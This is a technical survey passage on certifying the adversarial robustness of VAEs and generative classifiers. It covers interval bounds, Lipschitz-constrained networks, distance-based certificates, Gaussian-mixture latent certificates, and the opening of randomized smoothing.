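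Gowal and colleagues had found the same for classifiers. The interval bound can be very weak for a general network, but training the network on it, with a suitable loss and schedule, makes the bound tight. The training penalises the large weights and cancelling paths that make intervals wide. Tighter bounds do not necessarily make better training objectives. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* notes that, among methods that train on such bounds, those with the loosest bounds have given the best results.

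Training a network to keep intervals narrow also limits what it can learn, and more recent methods relax this constraint. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes training losses that combine attacks with bounds, with a stronger verifier used after training to prove robustness. It adds that the best certified classifiers still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than classifiers with only empirical robustness.

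Xu and colleagues tried one such method, SABR, with CIVET. SABR finds an adversarial image and propagates a small box around it; they used a tenth of the full radius. The resulting loss no longer bounds the worst case over the full box, but the certificate is still valid because it doesn't depend on how the weights were trained. In a preliminary CIFAR-10 run at radius 8/255, the certified error barely changed, from 0.0153 to 0.0151, while the clean error fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054.

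### Certificates for other generative models

Other recent certificates for generative models cover different properties. *Cert-LAS* (2026) certifies ownership watermarks in text-to-image diffusion models against changes to the model's weights. *RST* (Zhang, Peng and Zhang, 2026) certifies that a VAE's latent code carries a chosen kind of information about the input.

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) describes the method closest to CIVET's decoder step. It applies to trajectory generators for autonomous systems, both diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (generators trained against a network that tries to tell their output from real data). The user states a requirement in a formal language for behaviour over time. A verifier then bounds the generator's output over boxes in the latent space and keeps the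 boxes where every output meets the requirement.

CIVET derives its latent box from a perturbed input, whereas Giacomarra and colleagues can choose theirs. They then restrict the latent Gaussian to the boxes that passed verification, so every trajectory the model generates meets the requirement, and the remaining latent points keep their relative likelihoods. The method needs no retraining, so it has to bound networks that were not trained to have narrow intervals. Giacomarra and colleagues acknowledge that fast verifiers can give bounds too loose to use on larger models. Their guarantee also covers only what the model generates from its own noise, not how it responds to a perturbed input image.

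## Bounding a variational autoencoder with Lipschitz constants

An interval certificate starts from the box around one image, so each new image needs a new calculation. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change anywhere, so a bound built on it can hold for every image, including unseen ones. Barrett and colleagues trained VAEs whose encoder and decoder have Lipschitz constants chosen in advance, then proved a bound on how far a perturbation of a given l2 length can move the reconstruction.

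Lipschitz constants multiply when networks are composed, so if the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most $b$ and the decoder by at most $a$, the two together stretch them by at most $ab$. In the toy VAE of the previous section, the encoder mean $2x$ doubles distances and the decoder $z/2$ halves them. The product is 1, as expected for a model that copies its input. The bound must still account for the random draw between the two networks.

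### A tolerance for outputs that always change

A VAE's reconstruction, unlike a classifier's label, moves with almost any change to the input, so a certificate has to allow some movement. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore proposed a tolerance $r$ and asked that the reconstruction be more likely than not to stay within it. Barrett and colleagues let the required probability vary. A model $f$ is $(r,\epsilon)$-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ of the input $x$ if

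$$P\big(\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le r\big)>\epsilon$$

In this section $\epsilon$ is a probability, not an l-infinity radius. The two outputs come from separate runs of the model, so $r$ has to exceed the ordinary variation between runs. An $(r,\epsilon)$-robustness margin is a radius $R$ such that the condition holds for every perturbation shorter than $R$.

Camuto and colleagues had already derived a formula for this margin, but it cannot serve as a certificate. It leaves out terms that vanish only as the perturbation approaches zero, and it assumes that the perturbation affects the encoder's mean but not its standard deviation. It also depends on the encoder's slope at each image, which one can measure only after training.

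### From a shifted image to a shifted reconstruction

In Theorem 1, Barrett and colleagues assume that the decoder, encoder mean and encoder standard deviation have Lipschitz constants $a$, $b$ and $c$, respectively. Let $s$ be the Euclidean length of the encoder's standard deviation vector for the clean image.

The proof first considers the distance between latent codes, because two reconstructions can lie more than $r$ apart only if their codes lie more than $r/a$ apart. The difference between the two codes is Gaussian, because the codes are independent Gaussians. Its mean has length at most $b\|\delta\|_2$, and its variances add up to at most $(c\|\delta\|_2+2s)^2$. Its length has no closed-form distribution, so the proof uses two bounds on the probability that it is large.

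Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. Applied to the squared distance between the codes, it limits the probability of a change larger than $r$ to

$$p_1=\frac{a^2\big(b^2\|\delta\|_2^2+(c\|\delta\|_2+2s)^2\big)}{r^2}$$

The alternative sets aside the shift in the mean and treats the rest as pure noise. After rescaling, the squared length of the noise follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussians, and a known bound on its tail gives

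$$p_2=C(d)\,\frac{u^{d/2}e^{-u/2}}{u-d+2},\qquad u=\frac{(r/a-b\|\delta\|_2)^2}{(c\|\delta\|_2+2s)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions and $C(d)=\exp\{\tfrac12(d-(d-1)\log d)\}/\sqrt{\pi}$. This bound requires $d\ge2$, $u>d-2$ and a shift $b\|\delta\|_2$ no longer than $r/a$. The reconstruction then stays within $r$ with probability at least $1-\min\{p_1,p_2\}$.

Markov's inequality uses only the mean, so its bound is loose at high probabilities. In the toy VAE, a perturbation of 0.1 moves the reconstruction by less than about 0.22 in 95% of pairs of draws, but the Markov bound guarantees 95% only when $r$ reaches 0.63. The chi-square bound falls off exponentially and is tighter at high probabilities, but it can't help with the toy model, which has only one latent dimension.

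### A margin for one image and a margin for all of them

To get a margin, one fixes $\epsilon$ and looks for the longest perturbation that keeps $p_1$ or $p_2$ at or below $1-\epsilon$. For the Markov bound this means solving a quadratic equation, and the solution simplifies to

$$m_1(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(b^2+c^2)(1-\epsilon)(r/a)^2-4b^2s^2}-2cs}{b^2+c^2}$$

A numerical search finds the corresponding $m_2(x)$ for the chi-square bound. Both radii are valid, so the larger one gives the stronger guarantee. The proof is the better source for an implementation, because the paper's printed formula has $s$ in one place where the proof has $s^2$. This error makes the radius too small when $s$ is below 1 and too large when $s$ is above 1.

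The image enters these margins only through $s$. Theorem 3 removes that dependence by giving the encoder the same standard deviations $\sigma$ for every input. A perturbation then cannot widen the noise, $c$ drops out, and the Markov margin becomes

$$m_1=\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2-4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

Every quantity on the right is a design choice. One can set $r$, $\epsilon$, $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$ and compute the radius before training the model. An upper limit on the encoder's standard deviations would work equally well. The standard deviations can also be fixed after training, because the bound depends only on the values used at test time.

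### The radius in numbers

Barrett and colleagues used $r=8$ and $\epsilon=0.5$ in their experiments on margins. With these values, a deviation norm $\|\sigma\|_2$ of 0.1, 10 latent dimensions and a constant of 5 for both encoder and decoder, $r/a$ is 1.6 and the Markov margin is $\sqrt{0.5\times2.56-0.04}\,/\,5\approx0.22$. If both constants are 10, $r/a$ is 0.8 and the margin is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.64-0.04}\,/\,10\approx0.05$. The table adds the chi-square margin and some higher probabilities.

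| Encoder and decoder constants | Required probability $\epsilon$ | Markov radius | Chi-square radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.99 | none | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.95 | none | none |

Doubling both constants cuts the Markov radius to about a quarter because the perturbation passes through both networks. The encoder turns it into a latent shift up to twice as long, and the decoder can then double the effect of that shift. Without the noise term, the margin would be $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}\;r/(ab)$, which falls to exactly a quarter when $a$ and $b$ double. The noise makes the reduction slightly larger because the decoder amplifies it too. If the decoder constant reaches about 28 in this example, the noise alone uses up the whole tolerance and the Markov radius falls to zero.

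Within the range that Barrett and colleagues tried, the deviation norm matters much less than the Lipschitz constants. With constants of 5, raising the norm from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the Markov radius only from 0.22 to 0.20, and they also saw this difference in influence in their experiments. Their proof treats noise only as extra distance, so more noise always shrinks the radius. In Camuto and colleagues' formula, however, a larger deviation can widen the margin because the codes of the clean and perturbed images then overlap more.

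These guarantees are weak in absolute terms. For perturbations of length 0.22, the guarantee allows the reconstruction to change by a length of 8, and by more in up to half of all draws. A change of length 8 is equivalent to turning 64 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels from black to white. The mean squared difference is 0.082, about 35 times the clean reconstruction error of the ordinary VAE that Xu and colleagues trained.

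Some of the weakness comes from loose steps in the proof. For the chi-square bound, the proof divides the squared noise in each latent direction by the combined variance of all directions. If the ten standard deviations are equal, dividing by the variance of a single direction is also valid, and the radius for constants of 5 and $\epsilon=0.5$ rises from 0.18 to 0.29. A model with no noise would get $8/25=0.32$. The method also assigns the decoder's final sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, although a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. A decoder built for a constant of 5 therefore has one of at most 1.25, and the Markov radius could be 0.90 instead of 0.22. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, since the margins they estimated with attacks were larger.

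### Building networks with a chosen constant

The theorems need upper limits on $a$ and $b$ that hold everywhere. Barrett and colleagues took their construction from *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018). This construction makes every layer, and therefore the whole network, 1-Lipschitz, then scales the layers up to the desired constant.

A linear layer stretches different directions by different factors, the singular values of its weight matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of them. One could simply divide the matrix by that value, but then the layer would shrink every other direction, and a deep network would lose much of its signal. Orthonormalizing the matrix sets all singular values to 1 instead. Björck iteration does this by repeating

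$$W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^{\top}W)\big)$$

Each step replaces a singular value $v$ with $v(3-v^2)/2$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) ensure convergence by first rescaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. Stopping early then keeps the certificate valid, because values that start below 1 approach it from below. The layer may shrink some inputs more than intended, but its Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1.

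The iteration is differentiable and runs inside each forward pass, so gradient descent can train the weights through it. Barrett and colleagues used three steps per pass for most of training, then raised this to 50 to make the matrices converge. The converged matrices can replace the originals, so the iteration does not need to run at test time.

The activation function also matters. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it blocks the gradient of every unit whose input is negative. Anil and colleagues proved that a network with this kind of weight constraint and ReLU activations cannot even represent the absolute value function. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the units within small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. To compute $|x|$, a first layer can output $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. GroupSort puts the smaller first, and the next layer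 subtracts it from the larger and divides the difference by $\sqrt2$. According to Brau and colleagues, later work showed that ReLU regains this expressive power in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

A network with $L$ layers reaches a Lipschitz constant of $M$ by multiplying each layer's output by $M^{1/L}$. Barrett and colleagues' encoder and decoder have three layers each, so the factor per layer is about 1.71 for a constant of 5 and about 2.15 for a constant of 10.

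The certificate is valid only if the bound on the Lipschitz constant is correct. Some other methods estimate a layer's largest singular value by power iteration, which approaches it from below. Dividing the weights by an estimate that is too small leaves the layer's Lipschitz constant above 1, so the claimed radius is too large. Brau and colleagues also warn that the proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas programs use rounded ones. They cite an audit of a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded classifiers. In one demonstration, a model was certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at l2 radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

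### Choosing the constants, and what happens to the latent space

With a standard Gaussian prior, Barrett and colleagues found Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Constants below 5 degraded the reconstructions too much, and models with constants above 10 were about as robust as ordinary VAEs. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports a trade-off in the same direction for MNIST autoencoders, whose reconstruction error fell as their decoders were allowed to distort distances more.

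The constraint also makes the encoder spread its codes widely over the latent space, whereas an ordinary VAE keeps them close to the prior. Some spreading is unavoidable because of the decoder's Lipschitz constant. If $a=5$, reconstructions that lie 10 apart need codes at least 2 apart, and the prior has a standard deviation of only 1 in each direction. Moving the codes outwards raises the KL divergence, but Barrett and colleagues suggest that the gain in reconstruction usually outweighs this penalty.

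This matters when the model generates images. A code drawn from the prior may fall in a region the decoder never saw during training. The encoder's distributions for different images may also stop overlapping. The latent space then acts like a look-up table, and points between two codes no longer correspond to meaningful images.

The remedy is to multiply the KL term in the training objective by a factor $\beta$ greater than 1, as in the β-VAE. With fixed standard deviations, only the means can change the KL term, so the extra weight pulls them towards zero. In Barrett and colleagues' experiments with two latent dimensions, this reduced the spread, which supports their explanation. The extra weight doesn't affect the certificate, because the Lipschitz constants and the standard deviations stay the same.

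### When to prefer Lipschitz constants to intervals

A Lipschitz bound is the natural choice when the guarantee must cover all inputs and be known in advance. CIVET can train a model to have narrow intervals, but the verifier must run on each image to find its bound. Theorem 3 gives a radius before training starts, and it also holds for images unlike any in the data.

Lipschitz constants also suit l2 perturbations, since they too measure l2 distance, but they suit l-infinity perturbations badly. On MNIST, the largest l-infinity ball inside an l2 ball of radius 0.22 has a radius of only $0.22/28\approx0.008$, whereas CIVET's experiments used radii of 0.1 and 0.3. When Xu and colleagues compared the two methods under l-infinity perturbations, the Lipschitz-VAEs also reconstructed clean images less accurately.

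At the radii proved so far, the advantage for l2 perturbations is smaller than it seems. No pixel can change by more than the perturbation's l2 norm, so an interval certificate at l-infinity radius 0.3 also covers every l2 change up to 0.3. On MNIST, CIVET's certified mean squared error at that radius was 0.0274 on average, with 95% probability. This puts the reconstruction within an l2 distance of about 4.6 from the original image, which is tighter than a tolerance of 8 with 50% probability. Intervals are worth trying first for certifying particular images against small l2 changes.

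How well this method works may depend on the architecture. Barrett and colleagues used only fully connected networks, but Brau and colleagues describe several newer ways to build convolutional layers with a known Lipschitz constant. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because they multiply the input by weights that depend on it. Modified versions with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

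## From class likelihoods to a certified label

Certifying a label requires both the lower bound on the ELBO from the earlier sections and an upper bound on the score of every rival class, because a perturbation may change the label by raising a rival's score.

### The floor-and-ceiling condition

Let $s_c(x)$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $c$. Suppose that, for every image in the perturbation set, the true class $y$ scores at least $\underline{s}_y$ and each rival $c$ scores at most $\overline{s}_c$. The label cannot change if

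$$\underline{s}_y\;>\;\max_{c\neq y}\overline{s}_c$$

For example, suppose the true class's score stays within $[-36,-32]$ and the best rival's within $[-50,-37]$. The true class's lowest possible score, −36, is higher than the rival's highest, −37, so the label is provably stable. The other two limits do not affect this result. If some classes are more common than others, one first adds $\log p(c)$ to each score.

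This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes the attacker can use one perturbation to lower the true class's score and another to raise the rival's, whereas a real attack must use the same perturbation for both. Suppose that darkening an image lowers both scores by up to 6, from −32 to −38 for the true class and from −37 to −43 for the rival. The ranges overlap, so the test fails, even though the true class leads by 5 throughout. Bounding the difference between the scores directly would avoid this problem. Certificates for ordinary classifiers do this in the network's last layer, but if each class has its own VAE, the scores share only the input image, and there is no common layer in which to subtract them.

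### Why the ELBO gives only the floor

A class's ELBO never exceeds its log-likelihood, so a lower bound on the true class's ELBO is also a lower bound on its log-likelihood. But an upper bound on a rival class's ELBO is not necessarily an upper bound on that class's log-likelihood, which can be higher.

If the ranges in the first example are ELBOs, the true class's log-likelihood is at least −36 everywhere in the ball. The rival's ELBO never exceeds −37, but if it is 3 below the log-likelihood for some image, the rival's log-likelihood there could be −34. A classifier that applies Bayes' rule to the exact likelihoods might then choose the rival. The proof therefore holds only for a classifier defined by its ELBO scores, such as a diffusion classifier.

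Even for ELBO scores, computing the ceiling requires lower bounds on the rival's KL divergence and squared reconstruction error. Condessa and Kolter give formulas for both, though their own certificate uses neither. The formulas take the smaller of the values at the two ends of each interval, which is wrong when the minimum lies between them. If a latent mean ranges over $[-1,2]$, the endpoints give a smallest square of 1, but the true minimum is 0. The same error arises when the range of a standard deviation includes 1, or when a pixel's range overlaps that of its reconstruction. A ceiling computed this way can be too low, which could certify a label that an attacker can change.

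With the formulas corrected, the upper bound on a rival class's likelihood is sound but may be too high to be useful. If the interval for every reconstructed pixel overlaps the interval for the corresponding input pixel, the lower bound on the rival's reconstruction error is zero, the same as for a perfect reconstruction. Certified training keeps a VAE's intervals narrow around the images it trains on. If a VAE is trained only on threes, nothing in its training keeps the intervals narrow around a seven, where it has to act as a rival.

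There is a way to put a ceiling on the likelihood itself. With a Gaussian decoder, $p(x\mid c)$ is an average, over codes $z$ drawn from the prior, of Gaussian densities centred on the decoded images $g_c(z)$. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so

$$\log p(x\mid c)\;\le\;-\frac{d_c(x)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}+C,\qquad d_c(x)=\min_z\|g_c(z)-x\|_2$$

where $C$ is a constant. The bound ignores how little of the prior may lie near the best code, so it can be very loose, but it does hold for the exact likelihood. It depends on the image only through $d_c(x)$, the distance to the nearest image that the class's decoder can produce.

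### Certifying a classifier that compares distances

One can drop likelihoods altogether and choose the class with the smallest $d_c(x)$. This classifier has a remarkably simple certificate. Let $z^*$ be the code of the nearest image to $x$. After a perturbation $\delta$, the image $g_c(z^*)$ is at most $d_c(x)+\|\delta\|_2$ away, by the triangle inequality, and the new nearest image cannot be further than that. Running the argument backwards from $x+\delta$ to $x$ gives the opposite bound, so

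$$|d_c(x+\delta)-d_c(x)|\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2$$

At worst, a perturbation of length $\rho$ moves the image $\rho$ further from the true class and $\rho$ closer to a rival. The label is safe as long as

$$\rho\;<\;\tfrac12\Big(\min_{c\neq y}d_c(x)-d_y(x)\Big)$$

Distances of 3.0 to the true class and 4.2 to the nearest rival give a radius of 0.6.

The argument holds for any decoder, including a deep, irregular one with no known Lipschitz constant and no training for narrow intervals. Measuring distance by the largest pixel difference gives an l-infinity radius in the same way. The distances are measured only from the clean image, so one calculation per class covers the whole ball.

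Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, built a classifier of this kind from a generative adversarial network that takes the class as an input. For each class, the classifier runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random codes and keeps the best result. The score is the distance plus a penalty for codes that are improbable under the prior. The penalty does not depend on $x$, so the half-gap rule applies to the combined score too.

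They call the classifier "robust by construction" but compute no radii. On MNIST it labelled 97.5% of clean images correctly, and 94.94% of a sample of 1,500 images after a PGD attack of l-infinity radius 0.4. The attacker had no access to the model and computed the perturbations on a substitute, which is a weaker test than attacking the model directly. The half-gap rule cannot explain this result. An l-infinity radius of 0.4 allows an l2 change of up to $0.4\times28=11.2$, so certifying it would take a gap of 22.4 between the distances, but no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, and most are much closer.

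### The global search behind the radius

The half-gap rule needs an upper bound on the true class's distance and a lower bound on each rival's. The upper bound is easy to find because any code gives one. If the search stops at an image 3.0 away when a closer one exists at 2.8, the computed radius is still valid, but smaller than it could have been.

Stopping the search early for a rival class can make the claimed radius too large. If the search finds an image at distance 4.2 but misses one at 3.4, the claimed radius is 0.6 when the correct one is 0.2. A valid lower bound on the distance must hold for every code, including those the search never visited. Minimising over a network's inputs in this way is the same sort of problem as finding the worst perturbation in a ball, which is hard in general.

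The difficulty grows with the number of latent variables, however, and a model may have very few. If the decoder has a known Lipschitz constant $a$ and every code lies within $h$ of some grid point, the true minimum distance is at most $ah$ below the smallest distance on the grid. If $a=5$, the allowed error is 0.1, and latent values lie between −3 and 3, two latent variables need about 45,000 grid points, which is easy, but eight need about $10^{21}$. A verifier could instead divide the latent space into boxes, bound the decoder's output over each with intervals, discard the boxes whose outputs must all be too far away, and split the rest. This can save a lot of computation, but the number of boxes may still grow exponentially with the dimension.

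A local search also only approximates $d_c(x)$. A slight change to the image can send gradient descent to a different local minimum, and the computed distance can then change by much more than $\|\delta\|_2$. The half-gap rule therefore certifies a classifier that uses the exact distances, but not the program that approximates them.

### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott and colleagues had put a distance argument of this kind to work in 2018. Their classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), uses one VAE per digit, each with eight latent variables, and replaces the encoder at test time with the latent search described earlier. The score of class $c$ is

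$$s_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(z,\sigma_q^2I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)-\frac{\|g_c(z)-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma_0^2}\Big]+C$$

where $\sigma_q$ is a fixed width. An ELBO would average the reconstruction error over random draws around $z$, but here the decoder runs once, at $z$ itself. This removes the sampling noise. It also means that the score no longer provably lies below the log-likelihood, but a certificate for the label doesn't need that.

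The KL term equals $\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2$ plus a constant $K_0$, so the score penalises codes far from the origin. For the floor, the proof keeps the code $z^*$ that was best for the clean image. Let $r$ be the distance from the clean image to its reconstruction $g_y(z^*)$. A perturbation of length $\rho$ increases that distance to at most $r+\rho$. The search might find a better code for the perturbed image, which could only raise the score, so

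$$s_y(x+\delta)\;\ge\;C-K_0-\tfrac12\|z^*\|_2^2-\frac{(r+\rho)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

For the ceiling, the proof waives the rival's penalty, as if its best code were at the origin, and lets the perturbation bring the image $\rho$ closer to the rival's nearest output:

$$s_c(x+\delta)\;\le\;C-K_0-\frac{(d_c(x)-\rho)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

The floor exceeds the ceiling when

$$\rho\;<\;\frac{d_c(x)-r}{2}-\frac{\sigma_0^2\|z^*\|_2^2}{2\,(d_c(x)+r)}$$

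and the certified radius is the smallest such value over all rivals, or zero if one of them is negative. The first term is the half-gap again. The second is what it costs to waive the penalty for the rival but not for the true class. With the earlier distances of 3.0 and 4.2, a decoder deviation $\sigma_0$ of 0.5 and a code with squared length 8, the radius falls from 0.6 to 0.46.

The paper's printed formula for the radius does not follow from its two bounds. Among other differences, the formula has $d_c$ where the derivation gives $d_c^2$. The paper's reported radii are therefore reliable only if its code used the correct formula.

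They also depend on the search finding the global minimum of $\|g_c(z)-x\|_2$ for every rival class. Schott and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times with different random seeds and put the error of the mean radius at 0.005. This shows that the search is consistent, but all ten runs could have missed the same code.

The table compares the bound with the attacks on MNIST. The binary version of ABS rounds every pixel to black or white before scoring. For each image, the attack distance is the length of the shortest successful perturbation that any of the l2 attacks found.

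| Model | Mean l2 lower bound | Median l2 attack distance | Accuracy under l2 attacks of length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.690 | 2.3 | 80% |
| Binary ABS | 0.601 | 1.3 | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | – | 1.5 | 53% |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 1.4 | 35% |
| Undefended network | – | 1.1 | 8% |

Attacks on ABS needed perturbations more than three times as long as the bound, although this compares a median with a mean. The bound is also well below 1.1, the perturbation size at which attacks fool an undefended network on half of the images. It still improved on the guarantees available at the time, such as the mean of 0.48 that Schott and colleagues cite for an earlier network with the same 99% accuracy.

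Some of the gap between 0.690 and 2.3 comes from the proof, which treats the worst movement away from the true class and the worst movement towards a rival as if one perturbation could always achieve both. Schott and colleagues note that requiring a single perturbation might tighten the bound. The attacks may also have been too weak, because the latent search blocks exact gradients and the gradient-based attacks had to estimate them numerically. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might favour the model. An attack designed for ABS, which moves the image step by step towards a rival's reconstruction, needed a median distance of 2.7, compared with 2.4 for the best single attack.

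For l-infinity perturbations, the paper gives a median radius of 0.06, compared with a median attack distance of 0.23. I would put little weight on the 0.06 because the printed lower bound for this case adds a positive amount to the true class's score for each pixel, whereas the worst perturbation lowers that score.

ABS did not perform well on harder images. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each class needs its own VAE and search.

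### Gaussian mixtures in a pretrained latent space

Both the ELBO's one-sided bound and the global search disappear if the class densities have a simple formula. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, obtain such densities by modelling an encoder's output rather than the image. A pretrained network $f$ turns the image into a vector $z=f(x)$, and each class $i$ gets one Gaussian with a mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ fitted to its training vectors. The score is

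$$s_i(z)=-(z-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)-\log\det\Sigma_i+2\log\pi_i$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the data. Up to a constant, this is twice the logarithm of the class's probability times its density. Choosing the highest score is therefore exactly Bayes' rule for the fitted mixture, a method that statisticians call quadratic discriminant analysis.

The difference between two such scores is a quadratic function of $z$, which one can bound directly. Let $m$ be the lead of the top class $y$ over the runner-up. A shift of length $\rho$ in the latent space reduces the lead over any rival by at most $2b\rho+\lambda\rho^2$. Here $b$ is the largest value, over all rivals $i$, of $\|\Sigma_y^{-1}(z-\mu_y)-\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)\|_2$, which measures how steeply the lead can fall. The number $\lambda$ limits how much the fall can accelerate. It is zero if no matrix $\Sigma_i^{-1}-\Sigma_y^{-1}$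 has a negative eigenvalue, and otherwise it is the size of the most negative one. Solving for the shift that uses up the whole lead gives the theorem's radius:

$$R_z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{b^2+\lambda m}+b}$$

If two equally common classes have unit covariance and means at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, a code at $(1,3)$ has squared distances of 10 and 18 to the means, so $m=8$. With $b=4$ and $\lambda=0$, the radius is 1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary between the classes. The half-gap rule, applied to the unsquared distances 3.16 and 4.24, gives only 0.54 because it bounds the two scores separately.

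This radius is in the latent space, but an attacker changes the image. If the encoder's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the image throughout the ball in question, the radius for the image is $R_z/L$. The theorem as printed multiplies only the square root by $L$, which overstates the radius by up to a factor of two whenever $L$ exceeds 1. The version in the proof multiplies the whole denominator by $L$, but wrongly includes an extra eigenvalue there.

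The larger concern is that Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate $L$. For each image, they use CLEVER, which samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the largest one. Sampling can miss the steepest direction. The latent radius is proven, but the image radius remains an estimate until someone proves a bound on $L$, so it is not a certificate in the sense used here.

That qualification applies to the results on photographs. The encoder is FARE-4, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks. Its weights stay frozen, and added layers learn to map each class to a compact, roughly Gaussian cluster in 128 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the classifier has a clean accuracy of 90.14% and a reported certified accuracy of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at l2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best competing figures, from methods in a 2023 survey, are 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%.

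On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper reports certified accuracy of 45.7% at radius 1.0 and 31.1% at 2.0. DensePure, a method based on a diffusion model, reaches 67.0% and 42.2%. Most of the competing methods use randomized smoothing, whose radii hold with a stated confidence, so the comparison is between estimated and proved radii. In the paper's tests on synthetic Gaussian mixtures, which need no encoder and avoid this problem, certified accuracy came close to accuracy under PGD.

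The paper's title refers to approximate structure because real latent vectors never follow a Gaussian mixture exactly. If $P$ is their true distribution, $Q$ the fitted mixture and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le\kappa$, the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{CertAcc}(P)\;\ge\;\mathrm{CertAcc}(Q)-\sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the set of latent vectors that the rule certifies. The inequality states that the probability of any set differs between the two distributions by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 can therefore lower the probability of the certified set by up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 the bound is vacuous. This set includes every vector with a stable label, even if the label is wrong, so the proof bounds a weaker quantity than certified accuracy as defined earlier.

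As evidence of a good fit, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class in both datasets passed a test of normality based on skewness and kurtosis, but passing it does not bound the divergence. The radius for an individual image would hold even if the latent vectors were nothing like Gaussian, because it follows from the algebra of the scores. The divergence matters only for predicting certified accuracy from the fitted mixture instead of measuring it on test images.

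### Changing the learned distribution instead of the input

Robustness can also mean that a prediction stays the same despite errors in the model. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, keep the input fixed and ask how far the learned probabilities can move before the predicted class changes. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies a class's prior probability by a separate probability for each feature of the input. The test again compares a lower bound for the predicted class, computed from the lowest allowed feature probabilities, with an upper bound for each rival, computed from the highest. The condition is exact here because each class has its own feature probabilities, so the worst cases for two classes can occur together.

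Suppose a classifier uses one feature, whose observed value has probability 0.8 under the predicted class and 0.3 under its rival, and the two classes have fixed, equal priors. If a perturbation replaces a fraction $\delta$ of each feature distribution with an arbitrary one, the lowest possible probability under the predicted class is $0.8(1-\delta)$ and the highest under the rival is $0.3(1-\delta)+\delta$. These are equal at $\delta=1/3$, which is the robustness value of the prediction. Detavernier and De Bock computed robustness values for three kinds of perturbation on 11 datasets, using naive Bayes and generative forests, which are mixtures of decision trees that model the features and the class jointly. Predictions with higher values were right more often. With one of the three measures, naive Bayes averaged 82.22% accuracy after rejecting the least robust 10% of predictions and 93.14%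 after rejecting the least robust 90%. A high value means that modest errors in the learned probabilities would not change the prediction, but an attacker who alters a single feature may still change it.

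## Randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser

Interval and Lipschitz certificates follow a perturbation through every layer of a network, and their bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels a classifier gives noisy copies of an image, so the classifier can have any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certified radius that later work uses. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet images.

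### From votes to a radius

Take any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and choose a noise level $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives an image the label that $f$ returns most often on noisy copies of it:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. With $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, $g$ returns the same label for every perturbation with an l2 length below

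$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

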